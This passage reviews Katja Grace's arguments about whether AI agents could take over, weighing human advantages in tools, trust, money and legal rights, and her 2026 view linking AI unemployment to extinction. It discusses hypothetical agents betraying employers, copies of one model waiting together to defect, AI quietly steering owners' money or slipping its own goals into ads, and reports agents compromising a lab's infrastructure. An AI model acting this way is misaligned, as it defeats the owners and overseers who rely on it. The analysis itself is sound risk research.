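Grace has since stopped treating the long-run total as the main uncertainty. In *Will AI end everything?*, a set of slides for a talk, she asks how much new cognitive labour there will be and answers "A lot more than human cognitive labor, eventually". She then proposes to ignore that question and ask how the labour will be divided.

The slides compare the thinking directed towards bad futures with the thinking directed towards good ones. This is a useful change to the product above, which counts only the attackers. If 1.5 million human-equivalents were plotting a takeover, it would matter a great deal whether the other 298.5 million were helping to stop them or doing unrelated work, such as writing advertisements. Grace's overall guess is that 14% of cognitive labour will go to the bad goals of AI agents.

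That would be a minority, but it would not guarantee safety, because the remaining 86% might not go towards a good future. Grace also leaves open whether the side with more thinking would win. She asks whether money and other kinds of power matter too, whether the various bad goals would conflict, and whether a fast or a slow scenario would make a difference. If most of the agents were copies of one model, the real share could be close to 0% or close to 100%, so the 14% would be a poor guide to any particular outcome.

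By April 2026, Grace expected the growth to come soon. Her post about new "guys" describes an "ocean of new cognitive labor" and compares the change to the beginning of farming. In this comparison, people have so far gathered thoughts that grew wild in human minds, and now they are building factories for them. This is much more than the minuscule fraction in her 2022 sketch, though that sketch described one possible world and was not her forecast.

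Grace worries more about who will control the thinking that AI copies add. Until now, everyone has been born with one brain's worth of thinking and has kept some for their own use, even while selling the rest to an employer. People use what they keep to follow politics, to negotiate and to notice when someone is cheating them. Doing these things becomes harder when the other side can buy a million times as much thinking.

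Grace says more thinking "seems actively great" and does not consider it an extinction risk by itself. She thinks an unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. She fears that these changes will arrive together with a great many new AI agents whose values nobody knows, and that those agents will end up controlling most of the new thinking.

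## Human advantages in tools, trust, money and rights

No matter how much thinking AI copies add, they will start out in a world where people own nearly everything, hold every office and can use AI themselves. Several of Grace's arguments in section C concern these human advantages, which might shrink the AI agents' lead over people or stop the agents from turning a lead into power. People would then lose control more slowly and have more chance to prevent it. Grace does not claim that these advantages would make a large population of AI agents weak.

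### People with the best tools

Grace calls human-level ability "a moving target", because people keep getting better tools. In her example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in late 2022 using an AI image generator. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI agent and a person with the best AI tools available at the time. If every new ability also becomes available as a tool, agents might never have an overwhelming lead at important tasks.

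Grace grants agents three advantages over tools. First, an equivalent tool might not exist, for instance if training cannot produce the ability without also producing an agent. Second, an agent knows the final goal of a job and can consider it at every stage, whereas a tool handles only its own part. Third, using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it while buying groceries, when other people wouldn't bother to get out a calculator. But anyone can get out a calculator for a large financial decision, so Grace thinks this third advantage matters mainly for brief, unimportant tasks. She imagines people with tool AI still doing most advanced science.

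Grace told Hear This Idea that people with tools would probably be less effective than AI agents, though she doubted that the agents' advantage would be huge. It would depend partly on how computing power was divided between agents and tools, including tools that keep agents in check. She cares about the size of the gap because a small one would create less pressure to hand power to AI, and governments could more easily offset it by subsidising human involvement or putting AI at a disadvantage.

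The main difficulty is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI does a fraction p of the job s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose a person's part took a tenth of the original time and AI does the rest a thousand times faster. The job is then about ten times as fast, while an agent that did all of it a thousand times faster would need about a hundredth of the time that the person with tools needs. In this case better tools widen the gap between the agent and the person. The problem is easy to miss in Grace's calculator example because the person's own deliberation takes up most of the time, and an agent would replace that deliberation. Human slowness matters less when something else limits the speed, such as an experiment that takes a year.

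One reader of Grace's essay wrote that about two decades after computers first beat the best human at chess, adding a person to a chess program no longer gave any advantage over the program alone. Another argued that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs must be better than a person and an AI. That doesn't quite follow, because a good partner makes up for one's weaknesses, and a second copy of the same AI has the same weaknesses as the first.

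Experiments suggest that people often hold AI back. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combines many studies of people working with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was 73% accurate, the person alone 55% and the two together 69%.

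The results of combining a person with an AI vary a great deal and depend largely on which is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an earlier analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations where the person was better than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 where the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human help will worsen performance at more and more tasks as AI improves.

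This finding counts against the hope that people with tools will keep up. But Grace's question was about the size of the gap, and half a standard deviation is hardly overwhelming. A single judgement is also a poor model of a long scientific project, in which people could delegate most of the work and step in only where they know more.

Even a modest advantage over AI tools could tempt people to use agents. The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are by definition better than tools at taking actions, so restricting AI to tools means giving up an economic advantage. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the size of that advantage by simulating one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which AI agents can replace them. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average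 between 2025 and 2045, with a median difference of 2.6 points.

Sytsma's simulations show how much growth a society might sacrifice by keeping people involved. They do not test whether agents are better than tools. He assumes that the agents are safe and that human population growth limits the economy without them. Replacing nearly everyone made a disproportionate difference, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Economies where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce gained 25 points or more, while those with partial replacement gained much less.

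### Tasks with room for improvement

An agent can greatly outperform people only at tasks with a lot of room for improvement. Grace notes that no machine can beat the best human players at tic-tac-toe. She thinks forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. Other tasks, such as predicting chaotic systems, have little room for improvement because they quickly become intractable, although human forecasters may not yet be close to the limit. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall but considers the question open.

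Grace expects more room for improvement where thinking speed holds work back, or where people use clumsy methods. For example, she says she seems to think about macroeconomics using her intuitions about water. Competition is harder to classify, because doing better than an opponent always helps, but if both sides improve, neither ends up ahead. In her sketch of a world with little headroom, incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence attorneys, and people soon learn to resist much better advertisements. Science has a brief golden age, after which it is extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main obstacle. She gives medicine as an example of a field where it wasn't, though one reader thought that good enough simulations might make thinking the main obstacle there too.

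Jenner and Treutlein replied that AI can be dangerous even if most tasks leave it little room to outperform humans. Some valuable tasks clearly leave plenty of room, which gives companies a reason to build very capable systems. Jenner and Treutlein think taking over the world does too, meaning that AI will be better at it than people are at defending against it.

They are right that a list of tasks like fork design is not very reassuring. Their claim about takeover is less certain, and they present it as what they guess most of their readers already believe. Defenders can use AI too, as with Grace's virtual attorneys. But a reader on the AI Impacts site pointed out that attackers might not need much headroom, since a slightly better military tactic can defeat a nation.

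The interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested that people might stay safe indefinitely if defensive tools improved as fast as power-seeking AI systems did. Grace said this was not necessarily a long-term solution, but that people might not need one if they could find another solution in the next round.

### Whether anyone would trust AI agents with the work

An employer may prefer a person even when an AI agent is somewhat better at the job. Grace says AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because people don't understand them well enough to know their values or predict their behaviour. Slight misalignment makes an agent slightly worse at the job, but even a perfectly aligned agent is risky to hire if the employer can't check its alignment.

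Suppose an agent is worth G more per year than a person with tools, and has a probability q of betraying its employer at a cost of L. The employer gains by using the agent only if G exceeds q × L. If q is 1% and L is $10 million, the agent must be worth over $100,000 a year more than the person. Trust therefore matters most when the agent's advantage is small, so this argument depends on the earlier ones about tools and headroom.

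But L includes only the employer's own losses. If an agent's betrayal contributed to a takeover, nearly all of the harm would fall on other people, and a self-interested employer would ignore that harm. Grace similarly expects companies to choose AI systems that pursue goals more strongly than is best for society, because others will bear some of the harm.

Copies complicate trust further. If all the copies of a model are waiting for the same opportunity to betray their employer, their million uneventful days of work give the employer no reason to trust the next copy, though the employer will naturally trust it.

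Grace's argument faces two obvious objections. One is that people already defer to AI without checking its values. The other is that once AI systems run companies, they need only trust one another, so human suspicion no longer keeps them out of work. The second objection assumes that people have already let AI run companies and that AI systems can check one another's values, which may be hard for them too.

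Evidence on how readily people defer to AI is mixed. In a radiology study described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doctors gave too little weight to AI predictions, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. Other users are far less careful. *The King and the Wizard*, a post on a personal blog, reported that 770,000 AI agents had joined Moltbook, a social network for agents, in one week. The agents could write code and fetch new instructions from the internet every thirty minutes, and some had access to their owners' payment details. Hobbyists risking their own money are not typical employers, and it is unclear from the count how many agents did anything useful. Still, some people will let an agent spend money without proof of its values.

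After agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down one service but kept using agents heavily, evidently because their work was too valuable to stop.

### Intelligence compared with money and position

Greater intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. Grace knows of no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence will eventually overcome disadvantages in all the others.

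Grace points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Greater intelligence also does not let elephants rule gnats.

The gnats are an awkward example for an argument about copies, because they hold their own against elephants partly through their numbers, and AI copies could be both numerous and intelligent. The earnings figures are also less reassuring for a large group than for an individual. A million copies that each earned an extra $10,000 a year would bring in $10 billion a year, which could buy considerable influence if they kept the money and spent it together.

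Grace cites the wide range of human chess ability to answer the objection that people are too similar for comparisons among them to reveal much about a much smarter machine. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. Under the usual formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points, so a gap of 2,000 gives the weaker player about one point per 100,000 games.

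A reader replied that Grace had switched from general intelligence to a skill that depends more on practice, and argued that skill in the relevant field does bring huge advantages. This is a good objection, because superhuman AI would presumably be better than people at skills such as investing and negotiation, as well as at IQ tests. But AI systems would start with almost no money or legal standing, whereas chess players start with equal pieces. A chess master who started without a queen and both rooks might well lose to a decent amateur.

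How long AI systems would hold fewer resources than humans depends on how much faster their resources grow. If humans start with resources H, AI systems start with A, and the AI systems' annual growth rate is higher by r, they catch up after ln(H/A)/r years. Starting with 1% of the total, they would need about 92 years if their growth rate were 5 percentage points higher, but only about 9 years if it were 50 points higher. So a small lead in ability could leave people many decades to respond, provided they noticed what was happening. The calculation assumes that AI systems keep what they earn.

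### Who keeps what AI systems earn

Grace expects companies to sell most of the thinking that AI systems do, and the buyers to benefit from it, as buyers of human labour do. AI systems could gain power from this work mainly through wages, but they presumably don't need wages to do what developers trained them to do, and people would probably own them. If the earnings go to the owners, Grace writes, AI systems are at a "severe disadvantage" in accumulating power. They might still gain a little influence through the work itself, for example by slipping material that furthers their own goals into advertisements they write.

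A person's power also varies enormously with other affordances, such as whether they are employed, a citizen or the president. In one of Grace's sketches, AI systems have no property or vote and people treat them with suspicion, which keeps them from gaining much power. But they are very persuasive, and there is a constant risk that people will give them power because they claim to be an oppressed minority.

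Some people already favour giving AI systems more rights. *The case for AI property rights* appeals to the historical connection between private property and civilisation. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses how AI systems might ask for the right to own property, sign contracts or bring legal claims. It says such requests could backfire, because people would probably see them as a sign of dangerous goals and demand more safety measures.

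A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's response suggested that AI systems might find it in their own interest to work for people in a market economy where people own most of the property. But an AI with no right to own anything has less reason to keep to that arrangement. Paying it wages would give it something to lose, though it would also give it a legal way to become rich.

Ownership may also protect people less than Grace's argument suggests. Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when someone relies on another party who knows more and wants something different. Shareholders have this problem with managers, who control a company's money without owning it. Someone who employs an AI to manage investments has to let it make choices they may not understand or have time to review. The agents with their owners' payment details could already spend money they did not own.

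Owners can still cancel a card or dismiss a manager, and courts will generally support them. That makes it hard for an AI to build up an obvious fortune of its own. These powers do less to stop an AI from quietly influencing how other people's money is used, especially if copies of one model work for thousands of owners and each owner sees only one account.

### Grace on unemployment and extinction

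In April 2026, Grace argued in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that AI agents could ruin humanity by these ordinary means. Her premises are that people will make AI that does everything better than humans, that they will turn it into agents that pursue their own goals, and that those agents will not want the right things. If the premises hold, she sees "every reason to expect ruin" even if no ultrapowerful AI exterminates anyone. The agents would outcompete people as workers and investors, and would be better at political strategy and persuasion.

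She regards unemployment as the most visible part of this wider loss. She finds it implausible that people would be unemployable but still do well at politics. They would keep only the power that AI systems gave them out of care for people. She therefore thinks unemployment could happen without extinction if people build AI that cares about them in the right way. Extinction could also happen without unemployment if a very competent AI decided to kill everyone.

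Grace was much more confident about what intelligence can achieve in 2026 than in 2022. In the earlier essay, she knew of no reason to think that intelligence would win out over other resources. In the later post, she writes that if powerful AI agents have their own agendas, "those agendas will win out". Part of the difference comes from the premises. The essay was about systems somewhat more capable than the best human, while the post starts with AI that is better at everything, which leaves less room for doubts about tools and the headroom for improving on human performance.

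The two texts are harder to reconcile on money. In 2022 Grace thought it quite plausible that AI systems' owners would take the systems' earnings. In 2026 she expects AI to outcompete people "as informed capital holders", but doesn't explain how AI systems would acquire capital.

The post does not retract the 2022 essay, however. Grace does not mention the essay, and her conclusion depends on AI agents having their own agendas, an assumption she questions in sections A and B of the essay. She had also allowed in 2022 that AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changed. Not all her ideas of April 2026 were new, either. In her post on cognitive labour, published two days earlier, Grace (2026) notes that she had covered the same thoughts in a 2023 talk.

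A reader of Grace's unemployment post on LessWrong objected that even total unemployment would not kill everyone. If one person controlled every AI system and shared nothing, that person and their family would still have food. The reader argued that AI systems with their own rights and agency were a separate issue from unemployment. That is true, but Grace includes agency among her premises, so the objection applies more to her title than to her argument. Another reader doubted that anyone would keep enough control of very capable AI to protect even themselves and their friends.

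A different objection was that there are many more ways than Grace lists for unemployment not to lead to extinction. For example, an economic crisis or public outcry might lead governments to ban or pause AI, or AI systems might attempt a takeover and fail. Mass unemployment would be obvious, and people who had lost their jobs could still vote.
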